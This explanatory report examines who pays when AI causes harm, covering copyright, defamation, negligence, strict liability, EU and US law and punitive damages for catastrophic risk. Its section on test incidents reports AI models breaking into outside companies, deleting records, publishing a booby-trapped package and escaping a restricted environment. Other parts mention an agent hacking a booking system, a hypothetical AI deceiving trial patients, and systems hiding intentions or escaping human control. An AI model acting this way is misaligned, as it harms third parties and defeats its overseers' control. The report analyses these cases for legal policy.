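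People who pass on a chatbot's false answer may also be liable. A newspaper that prints a chatbot's libel, for example, is responsible for its own article, and AEI thinks the victim would have a better chance suing the newspaper than the developer.

### Who makes the copy?

Copyright law is stricter than defamation law because anyone who makes an infringing copy is liable, even if they did not know the work was protected. Suppose a user asks an image generator for "Darth Vader on a beach" and gets a picture that infringes Disney's copyright. If the developer made the copy, it is directly liable. If the user made it, the developer can be only secondarily liable, meaning liable for the user's infringement.

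American courts usually ask whose deliberate act produced the copy. In a 2008 case about a cable company's remote video recorders, an appeals court held that the customers made the recordings, because they chose the programmes and pressed the button. An AI developer can argue that its users make the copies in the same way. But the cable customers recorded a finished programme as broadcast, whereas a person who asks for a picture of Darth Vader types five words and the model supplies the helmet, the cape and the composition. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court held that OpenAI was responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rather than the users who had typed simple requests.

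The Supreme Court made secondary liability much harder to prove in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its customers downloaded music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the court unanimously overturned the result, as SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records. It held that contributory liability, the main form of secondary liability, requires a company to intend that customers use its service to infringe, and that knowing some customers do so is not enough. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that copyright owners can show this intent by proving either that the company actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

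Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes that the Court's decision could affect generative AI. An image generator has many lawful uses, so its developer would not be liable merely for knowing that users often ask for Darth Vader. The developer would face a much greater risk of liability if it advertised the product with pictures of him.

Copyright owners can still argue that the developer itself made the copy. They can also claim vicarious liability, which applies to someone who has the power to stop an infringement and profits directly from it. The Supreme Court did not rule on that claim in *Cox*. Vicarious liability may suit AI developers better than internet providers, because a developer can block certain requests or check pictures before delivering them, while a provider can do little except disconnect a customer.

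The film studios' case against the image generator Midjourney could test these arguments. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit that September. Disney and Universal showed the court images of Darth Vader, Shrek and other characters that Midjourney had produced on request, and claimed both direct and secondary infringement. Midjourney replied that its training was fair use and that its terms forbid users to infringe. Like the other cases about generative AI, it appears to have been undecided in late October 2026.

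An injunction against Midjourney may matter more to Disney and Universal than damages. The studios listed about 150 works, so statutory damages could reach at most around $22.5 million. They put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million. A company of that size could treat the damages as a late licence fee, but it would have to redesign its product if a court ordered it to stop producing the studios' characters.

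### A veto after publication

Copyright owners can often get a copy removed without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website avoids damages for its users' uploads if it promptly removes infringing material after the owner sends a notice. If the uploader objects, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

The owner can have the material removed only after it is published. A website that complies pays nothing for the harm already done, as under the NO FAKES bill. Victims of intimate deepfakes have a similar right to quick removal, but someone libelled in a user's post does not, because of Section 230.

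Removal depends on the threat of liability, which *Cox* reduced. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices over two years. If knowing about infringement no longer makes a company liable, it has less reason to act on such notices. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority's reasoning "dismantles the statutory incentive structure that Congress created", according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). Websites that store the copies themselves still risk direct and vicarious claims, so most will probably keep removing them.

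The notice-and-takedown procedure in the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act is poorly suited to AI output. It protects websites that store what users upload, and it may not cover pictures that a company's own model generates. Removing one picture of Darth Vader also doesn't stop the next user from generating another. To be effective, a notice would have to make the developer block the character altogether. That would give Disney more than the law normally allows, because the block would also stop parodies and other pictures that might be fair use.

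### Who should pay for wrong advice?

American courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay for wrong information. In 1991 an appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A chatbot that answers one person's question about one mushroom is more like an adviser than an encyclopedia, so that precedent is less convincing for AI.

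Deployers, the companies that offer a chatbot to their customers, are easier to hold responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 because the chatbot on its website had misstated the airline's rules on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The choice is harder when a professional relies on AI and a client is harmed. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask whether the developer or the professional, whom they call the operator, should pay. The operator can check the AI's advice, and the developer can make it more accurate. If only one of them has to pay, the other has less reason to take these precautions.

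Their illustrative figures, read as thousands of dollars, can describe a surgeon. An operation earns the surgeon $4,000. For 30% of patients, it does $20,000 of harm and also costs the surgeon $4,000 in lost reputation. These odds are too poor to operate without more information, so the surgeon asks an AI system and operates only if it recommends surgery. "Accuracy" here means the chance that the system's answer rests on sound information. An answer that does is right, and any other answer is a hallucination, no better than a coin toss. For $200, the surgeon can run a check that exposes 80% of hallucinations.

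If surgeons are liable, they check every recommendation to operate, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it improves the system, but surgeons stop checking. Even a surgeon who discovered a hallucination would have a financial reason to operate, because the $4,000 fee is more than the expected $1,200 loss from damage to their reputation.

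The formulas give these results for 1,000 patients.

| Starting accuracy | Who is liable | Final accuracy | Successful operations | Harmful operations | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Surgeon | 50% | 385 | 15 | $1.12 million |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | 572 | 55 | $0.99 million |
| 80% | Surgeon | 80% | 574 | 6 | $2.04 million |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | 662 | 16 | $2.19 million |

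When the AI is inaccurate, it is better to make surgeons pay, because their checks prevent 60 of the 75 harmful operations. Besides costing $200, checking leads surgeons to cancel some operations that would have succeeded, because some hallucinations happen to be right. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch, and the developer's investment becomes more valuable than the checks. With these figures, making the developer pay becomes the better choice at a starting accuracy of about 65%. Above roughly 89%, surgeons wouldn't check even if they were liable, so making them pay would achieve nothing.

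At 80%, the rule with the higher total also harms ten more patients. This is an improvement under the model because the extra successful operations are worth more than the extra harm. A patient with a permanent injury might reasonably disagree, even after full compensation.

The case for developer liability depends on customers being unable to judge accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues find that if customers could judge it, operator liability would give the best result, because the developer could charge more for a more accurate system. Independent tests of AI systems could therefore give developers some of the same incentive to improve accuracy as liability does, though a hospital may learn little from a general test about how accurate a system is for its own patients.

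The model also includes a compromise in which the developer pays if the surgeon checked and the surgeon pays otherwise. This can encourage the surgeon to check and the developer to invest, but a court would need to know whether the surgeon checked and perhaps what the check found. It may also lead surgeons to make pointless checks to avoid liability.

De Chiara and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to copyright. A business that uses AI to write a song may not know that the tune copies an existing one, while the developer can reduce the risk of copying. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. Such a promise moves the cost of those claims to the developer by contract, which gives the developer a reason to prevent copying.

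The model can also help distinguish the defamation cases. The journalist in *Walters* could compare ChatGPT's summary with the lawsuit itself, so it was reasonable to expect him to check. A homeowner who reads that a solar company is in legal trouble has little reason to investigate and will probably call a competitor. Relying on readers to catch such errors therefore doesn't help, while Google can reduce them for everyone.

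All these results assume that whoever is liable can pay in full. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that if the developer or the operator could not, the best choice would change and safety rules set in advance might be necessary.

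## Which form of liability gives AI developers reason to prevent accidents?

A patient can ask how the hospital uses AI before agreeing to an operation, but AI can also harm strangers who had no chance to ask about it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person, who had never dealt with the man or with the company that built his agent.

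As with road accidents, a property rule can't protect people in that position. A company running delivery robots in a city of 500,000 would need permission from everyone a robot might hit, including visitors who had not yet arrived, and a single refusal would keep the robots out of the whole city. The law therefore has to protect strangers with some form of liability, and the main choice is between negligence and strict liability.

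### How much care is worth paying for

In the economic model of accidents, the best level of care is the one that minimizes the cost of precautions plus the harm still expected after taking them. Suppose an accident with a delivery robot does $100,000 of harm, and the developer can choose among three levels of testing for each robot each year.

| Testing | Cost | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
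|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Basic | $3,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Extensive | $6,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |

Basic testing is best. It costs $3,000 and prevents $6,000 of harm, while the next $3,000 would prevent only $2,000 more.

Under strict liability, the developer bears the cost of both testing and harm, so it chooses basic testing. Under negligence, a well-informed court would treat basic testing as reasonable care. A developer that skipped it would expect to pay $10,000 in damages, while one that did it would pay only the $3,000 cost of the tests. The developer therefore does the same amount of testing under both rules, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $4,000 of expected harm.

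Negligence works this well only if the court knows which precautions are worth their cost. If the court wrongly required extensive testing, the developer would comply, because $6,000 is less than the $7,000 it would pay for basic testing plus damages. That would waste $1,000. If the court accepted an industry habit of not testing at all, nobody would test. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm. This is an advantage while AI companies and their engineers still disagree about what good safety practice is.

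Either rule can fail to make developers test when victims can't prove their cases. Under negligence, a developer that does basic testing avoids all liability, so it will test as long as careless developers pay for more than 30% of their accidents. Under strict liability, testing reduces the damages but doesn't eliminate them, so the developer will test only if victims collect for more than 50% of accidents. Negligence can therefore work with fewer successful claims, but those claims are harder to win. If victims can trace 80% of accidents to the robot but can prove carelessness in only a third of those, careless developers pay for about 27% of accidents under negligence and 80% under strict liability, so only strict liability leads them to test.

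### The decision to send out the robot at all

The number of accidents also depends on how many robots are in use. Suppose a company has 600 robots on busy routes and 400 on quiet routes, all with basic testing. Before testing costs and damages, each robot earns $9,000 a year on a busy route or $5,000 on a quiet one.

Under negligence, the company earns $2,000 after testing from each robot on a quiet route, so it sends out all 1,000 robots. But each robot on a quiet route produces $5,000 of value and costs society $7,000 in testing and accidents. Under strict liability, the company pays the full $7,000, so it keeps the 400 robots meant for quiet routes in the warehouse. Society gains $1.2 million a year from the other 600, compared with $400,000 if all the robots go out.

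A court could in principle ask whether running the quiet routes was reasonable. Weil, a law professor, explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* why courts rarely do. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow about AI. They would examine how a developer tested a model, but probably not whether it should have trained or released a model that nobody fully understood.

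Strict liability can also discourage the use of AI products that are worth using. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that early AI products may bring society future benefits that today's customers won't pay for. If each robot on a quiet route also produced $3,000 of such benefits, perhaps by collecting data that made later robots safer, it would be worth using. Strict liability would still keep it out of use, so negligence would give the better result.

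The two rules can also affect research. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a monopoly whose robots can drive themselves or let a person drive. Under either rule, the company maintains the robots properly and the drivers take proper care, but the company may spend too much or too little on research. It spends the right amount only under strict liability, and only if a regulator also sets its output and the company charges each customer the most they would pay. No real market meets those conditions, so the result suggests that liability alone can't be relied on to guide research spending.

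### Should the law treat frontier AI like dynamite?

American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. People who blast rock with dynamite or keep a tiger pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. According to Weil, an activity qualifies only if it is uncommon and creates large risks despite reasonable precautions. He wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as abnormally dangerous.

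Weil favors strict liability mainly because the industry's best practices may not be good enough. Suppose a developer runs all the usual tests, but a user gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing under negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to act on that knowledge, for example by delaying the release until better safeguards existed.

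In response to the worry that liability will hold back innovation, Weil argues that it slows a developer only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want the developer to slow down. This argument is persuasive if the developer can charge for most of the benefits, but less so for a model that helps scientists find a cheap medicine, because patients may gain far more than the developer earns from the scientists' subscriptions.

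The legal category also fits some AI activities better than others. Only a few companies train frontier models, so training them is uncommon. But using chatbots is as common as driving, and courts apply negligence to ordinary driving despite its dangers. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Under negligence, victims would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Calo thinks negligence can still improve safety practices, as it has in computer security.

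Weil also accepts that some contributions to risk are too indirect for any lawsuit. If one company publishes a powerful model and its rivals rush out unsafe products in response, a person injured by a rival's product could not realistically sue the first company. Strict liability for the first company's own accidents would not cover the danger its release created.

### Making the company pay for every injury

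Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go further than the dynamite rule for physical injuries. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for every injury arising from the use of a driverless car, medical AI system or robot, whether or not anyone was careless. He sets three conditions for this "enterprise liability":

- The company can prevent accidents most cheaply, and liability will make it do so.
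- Consumers won't demand safer products. They misjudge risks, and their health insurers don't charge them more for using dangerous ones.
- The remaining accidents are separate, insurable events, so the company can include the cost of cover in its price.

The 1,000 robots in the earlier example meet the third condition if their accidents are independent. With basic testing, the company can expect about 40 accidents a year and will usually have between 28 and 52, so it can budget for them. But independence is less safe to assume for AI than for most machines, because every robot may run the same software. One faulty update could make hundreds of them fail to recognise wheelchairs on the same morning.

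Logue proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would award fixed benefits, and victims would lose the right to sue under state law. A pedestrian with a broken hip would get paid without spending years in court, but the benefits would have to be high enough to keep companies careful. In the robot example, if the fixed benefit were $40,000, skipping testing would cost the developer an expected $4,000, while basic testing and the remaining claims would cost $4,600. The benefit would have to exceed $50,000, half the actual harm, for testing to save the developer money.

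Logue rejects enterprise liability for AI that gives financial advice. When share prices fall, the adviser's clients all lose money at once, and the adviser could not have prevented it. Making the adviser pay would turn it into its clients' insurer against market losses. He would instead hold the adviser liable for careless or disloyal advice, and strictly liable for errors in carrying out a trade.

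Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict enterprise liability for physical injuries would make people pay, through higher prices, for coverage that often duplicates their own insurance.

### Can ordinary law do the job?

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts often don't need to know why an AI system did something, though many arguments for new rules start from the difficulty of finding out. Courts can ask whether the company behaved reasonably or whether a safer design was available, and neither question depends on what went on inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, gave Axios the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer fault from the event itself, much as it would with a human driver.

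Negligence is harder to infer when an error is not obvious. A medical system that misses one tumour in a thousand may be better than any radiologist. A patient whose tumour it missed would have to show that a reasonable developer could have done better, and the miss alone doesn't prove that.

Abraham and Sharkey think the more important choice is between one rule for all AI and different rules for different settings, and they favour different rules. Product liability, which makes sellers answer for defective goods, could cover a driverless car, and defamation law could cover a chatbot's false accusation. In other settings, courts would apply negligence, strict liability or new legislation. Different rules fit the facts of accidents better than a uniform rule does. But a single model may control a robot, advise a doctor and answer legal questions, so its developer could face three standards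 of care, and the parties would spend money arguing over which one applied.

Herbosch also thinks existing law can handle today's AI agents, with some adjustments. Negligence law already contains the care model as Learned Hand's test, under which a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. By that standard, a company is careless if it skips basic testing of the robots, but not if it skips only the extensive testing.

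It is harder to prove that carelessness caused a particular accident. Suppose testing would have cost $3,000 and cut the risk of an accident from 10% to 6%. This would have reduced expected harm by $4,000, so the developer should have tested. But testing would have prevented only 40% of the accidents. If courts require each victim to show a more than 50% chance that testing would have prevented her accident, every claim fails and the developer doesn't test.

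Herbosch suggests a solution from medical malpractice, where some courts award damages in proportion to the chance of recovery that the patient lost. Each robot victim would then receive $40,000, or 40% of the harm. The developer's expected payment would be $4,000 for each untested robot, enough to make it spend $3,000 on testing.

Herbosch also wants to change product liability. American courts usually impose liability without fault for manufacturing defects, such as a badly fitted sensor, but for design defects they ask whether a safer design would have been reasonable. Most harmful AI errors come from training, so courts will usually treat them as design defects. Herbosch would treat poor training data more like a manufacturing defect. This would help when a developer had used mislabelled pictures of pedestrians, but less so when the data was accurate and the model learned the wrong pattern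 from it.

Users would remain responsible for risks they understood. In Herbosch's view, a doctor who relies on a system despite knowing its error rate should be responsible for that decision, but a passenger can't be expected to judge a driverless car's software.

### Who keeps the evidence?

Liability can also change what a company records. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, studies AI that acts as a doctor instead of assisting one. Suppose the AI prescribes a drug and the patient ends up in hospital. The dose may have been wrong, the patient may have skipped pills, or the disease may have worsened anyway.

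If the medical record distinguishes harm caused by the system's errors from harm caused by patients skipping their pills, a court can make the developer pay only for the errors, which gives it the right incentive to prevent them. If the record contains only the prescription and the outcome, no rule works perfectly. Making the developer pay for every bad outcome would encourage accurate prescribing, but it would also compensate patients who skipped their pills. Reducing the payment would give patients more reason to follow the treatment, but it would give the developer less reason to improve the system's prescribing.

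A developer that designs both an AI doctor and its records could log every warning that the patient clicked through while discarding signs that the system was unsure about the dose. That would protect the company in court without improving patients' health. Chan calls such choices "algorithmic defensive design". In response, regulators could specify what the system must record, or courts could assume that missing information would have hurt the developer's case if the developer could easily have kept it.

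Chan finds that the best rule may be negligence, strict liability or even no liability, depending on the quality of the record. This supports Abraham and Sharkey's case for different rules, but it also means that a legislature should decide what companies must record before it chooses liability rules.

### Europe's product law and America's bills

The EU has moved part of the way towards strict liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

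A victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Global Law Experts explains that courts may presume the defect, or its link to the harm, and leave the company to disprove it. This will help victims who can't afford to hire engineers to examine a model. However, a company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers often discover a model's dangerous behaviour only after building it.

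The directive also leaves out many losses. It compensates people, not companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. If a shopping agent spends €5,000 on the wrong flights, the customer has to claim under contract or national law. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

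A second directive would have helped victims who had to prove fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission decided that governments were unlikely to agree on the directive, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records its formal withdrawal in October 2025. Even a modest presumption can change behaviour. In the robot example, careless developers would start testing if the share of accidents they pay for rose from 27% to 31%.

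The proposal may return, since Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law in a European Parliament debate in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them, and a fine doesn't compensate the person injured.

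In the United States, victims mostly rely on state law. The federal AI LEAD bill, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous systems. The bill had apparently not become law by August 2026, when Axios described the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the main federal law specific to AI. Like the NO FAKES bill, the AI LEAD bill will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends.

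California has made a smaller change, which doesn't affect the choice between negligence and strict liability. Since January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows.

### When models under test broke into other companies

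In 2026, several AI developers learned that models they were testing had entered outside companies' computers. Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had reached the real internet during three of these exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but it had misunderstood the set-up built by its testing partner, Irregular, and neither company noticed the open connection. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

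| Model | What it did | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Took passwords, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package | 15 systems ran it; the model entered a security company's database |
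| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model realised the target was real and stopped |

Under strict liability, the affected companies would have to prove only that Claude caused their losses. Anthropic's records of what the models did would probably settle that. Under negligence, they would also have to show that Anthropic or Irregular failed to take reasonable care.

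People suing for negligence would have good evidence. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. Checking a connection costs little compared with the harm a capable hacking system can do, so failing to check looks careless under Hand's test.

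Foreseeability is harder to prove. Anthropic could argue that it had no reason to expect a partner's practice network to connect to real companies. But it had already reported milder reckless behaviour by its models, including a search for users' passwords. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect victims to find foreseeability easier to argue if such breaches become more frequent. A developer that leaves the same kind of connection open in 2027 will find it much harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

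American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, so the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted may have a stronger claim than one that only had to change its passwords.

Several parties might share the cost of an accident. Suppose a company lost $200,000 and a jury assigned 50% of the fault to Anthropic, 40% to Irregular and 10% to the company itself for using a weak password. Anthropic would owe $100,000 and Irregular $80,000, unless their contract divided the cost differently. The division would also differ for a separate incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran that test and had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

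Testing a model's hacking skills without its usual safeguards seems a better candidate than running a chatbot for the strict liability that applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Few companies run such tests, and the model's task in them is to attack. But this kind of strict liability is for dangers that remain despite reasonable care. If disconnecting a cable would have prevented the harm, negligence law already covers it.

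OpenAI's case is closer to dynamite. In July 2026 its models escaped from a restricted test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If nobody can reliably contain such models, a negligence rule will leave victims to bear some of the harm, while strict liability would make the developer consider whether to run the test at all.

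European product law would give the companies little help in any of these cases, because it doesn't compensate businesses and the models were still in testing, not yet on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the incidents have intensified the European debate over who is responsible for harm a product causes before its release.

Hacking law normally works as a property rule, backed by criminal penalties, though the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a developer may be reckless if it disables safeguards on a capable model and leaves it a connection to the outside. The argument fits OpenAI, which had kept one restricted link open, better than Anthropic, which believed there was no link.

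Recklessness may not be enough, however, because the provision they cite covers damage caused recklessly by someone who intentionally entered the computer without permission. They point to a 1991 ruling against the creator of a program that spread across university and military computers. But he released it to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI can say it wanted its models to stay inside the test. A developer in that position is more like a careless driver than a thief, unless courts decide that an AI agent's intentions count as its developer's. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

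The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach seeks an injunction. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" computers without permission and from using unfair business practices that threaten the public. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Because the group was not the company hacked, it will have to show that it lost money or property of its own. An order against knowing access might also change little, since OpenAI could say it didn't know about the access. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its models were responsible, according to Tech Policy Press.

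Slow detection weakens every form of liability. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. It found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, and later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer that never looked might have paid nothing, because the victims would not have known whom to sue. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability on its own "perverse" in some respects, given how much society relies on developers to discover these risks. A duty to monitor tests and report break-ins would reduce developers' incentive not to look, under any liability rule.

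## What if the harm is too large to pay for or insure?

Negligence and strict liability both work by making a company pay damages, so neither works well when the company can't pay. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages they owe "judgment-proof". A driver with no savings can be judgment-proof, and so can a rich company if it causes a large enough disaster.

### Why a company ignores harm it can't pay for

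Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $10 million. If a precaution costing $50 million a year would remove the risk, the developer will decline it, even though it would prevent twice that much expected harm. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $50 billion.

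*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a power company with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Because the company can lose only $100 million, it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $6 million and halves the developer's risk. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer only $5 million in expected payments, so the developer declines it. Under negligence, a developer that takes all the care a court would require owes nothing, so the same precaution saves $10 million and the developer takes it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* disputes the general ranking, finding that strict liability leads to more care when precautions cost money instead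 of effort. Negligence still does better in this example because $6 million is tiny compared with the developer's $10 billion.

Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to insure. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, and $90 million of that would pay for losses that the developer's victims would otherwise bear.

One remedy Shavell considered was making a richer party liable as well. If a parent company worth $200 billion had to pay the developer's debts, it would expect to lose $100 million a year and would insist on the $50 million precaution. This helps only if the parent can control what the developer does.

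No parent company could pay for the worst disasters. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), so a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. Damages could not be collected at all after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue.

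The patients would receive ordinary compensation. The court would then ask what risk of an uninsurable catastrophe the developer should have seen when it trained and released a system that might behave this way. It would add a share of that expected harm to each patient's award. The formula, from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

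- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%.
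- E_A is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

The developer in the earlier example could pay $10 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe, which leaves $90 billion uncollectable. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening, N is $90 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that the system deceives 200 patients and does $100,000 of harm to each. The harm would total $20 million, so C_T is $2 million, counting only these smaller accidents. If E_P equals E_A, each patient receives $90 million × ($100,000 / $2 million), or $4.5 million, on top of compensation.

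The 200 patients together would receive $900 million in punitive damages. Since there is a 10% chance of this, the developer expects to pay $90 million, which equals the harm it could previously ignore. If the $50 million precaution prevents both the deception and the catastrophe, the developer will now buy it.

The last part of the formula directs the money towards the most revealing accidents. Suppose half of the $2 million came from deception, with a value of 1, and half from misread charts, with a value of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. A deceived patient would receive $7.5 million, and a patient with the same injury from a misread chart would receive $1.5 million.

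Weil suggests that courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system has actually done, because the developer would withdraw it after the accident. This would undo much of the effect of punitive damages whenever the accident was unlikely beforehand. In the example, the court would set C_T at $20 million instead of $2 million, and the total punitive award would fall from $900 million to $90 million. The developer's expected punitive payment would be only $9 million, so it would again decline the precaution.

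### Is the award a price or a prohibition?

Weil's proposal is a liability rule, even though an award of $900 million for $20 million of injuries looks like a property rule. Punitive damages usually protect a veto, as they did for the couple whose land a company crossed with a mobile home, but Weil's award sets a price. It is large because it charges the developer for a harm that usually goes uncompensated. On average, the developer pays what its conduct is expected to cost other people. If releasing the system is worth $500 million a year, the developer can release it, pay when things go wrong and still profit.

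When the possible harm is extreme, the difference between property rules and liability rules matters less. A one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected cost of $80 billion, at $10 million a life and without counting future generations. Few systems would earn enough to cover that, so the price would work much like a ban. But people would still have no right to refuse the risk, and most of them wouldn't be compensated for it, since the money would go to whoever suffered the smaller accident.

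### Will there be enough near misses?

The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening much more often than catastrophes. The next table keeps the developer's risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and varies the chance of the clinical trial accident.

| Yearly chance of the smaller accident | Such accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages for each | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | $900 million | Yes |
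| 1% | 10 | $9 billion | Barely |
| 0.1% | 1 | $90 billion | No |

In Weil's general version of this limit, punitive damages can cover harms up to the largest insurable loss multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At that figure, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover about $10 trillion in harm, enough for a disaster that killed a million people. With ten near misses, they would cover only about $100 billion.

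Weil replies that the accidents don't have to occur, as long as developers expect them to. He thinks a system with narrow goals might reveal its faults early because it has no reason to hide them, and a more ambitious one might try to escape human control and fail. A system capable enough to hide its intentions until it could succeed would give no warning. Weil accepts that other policies would be needed if near misses are rare.

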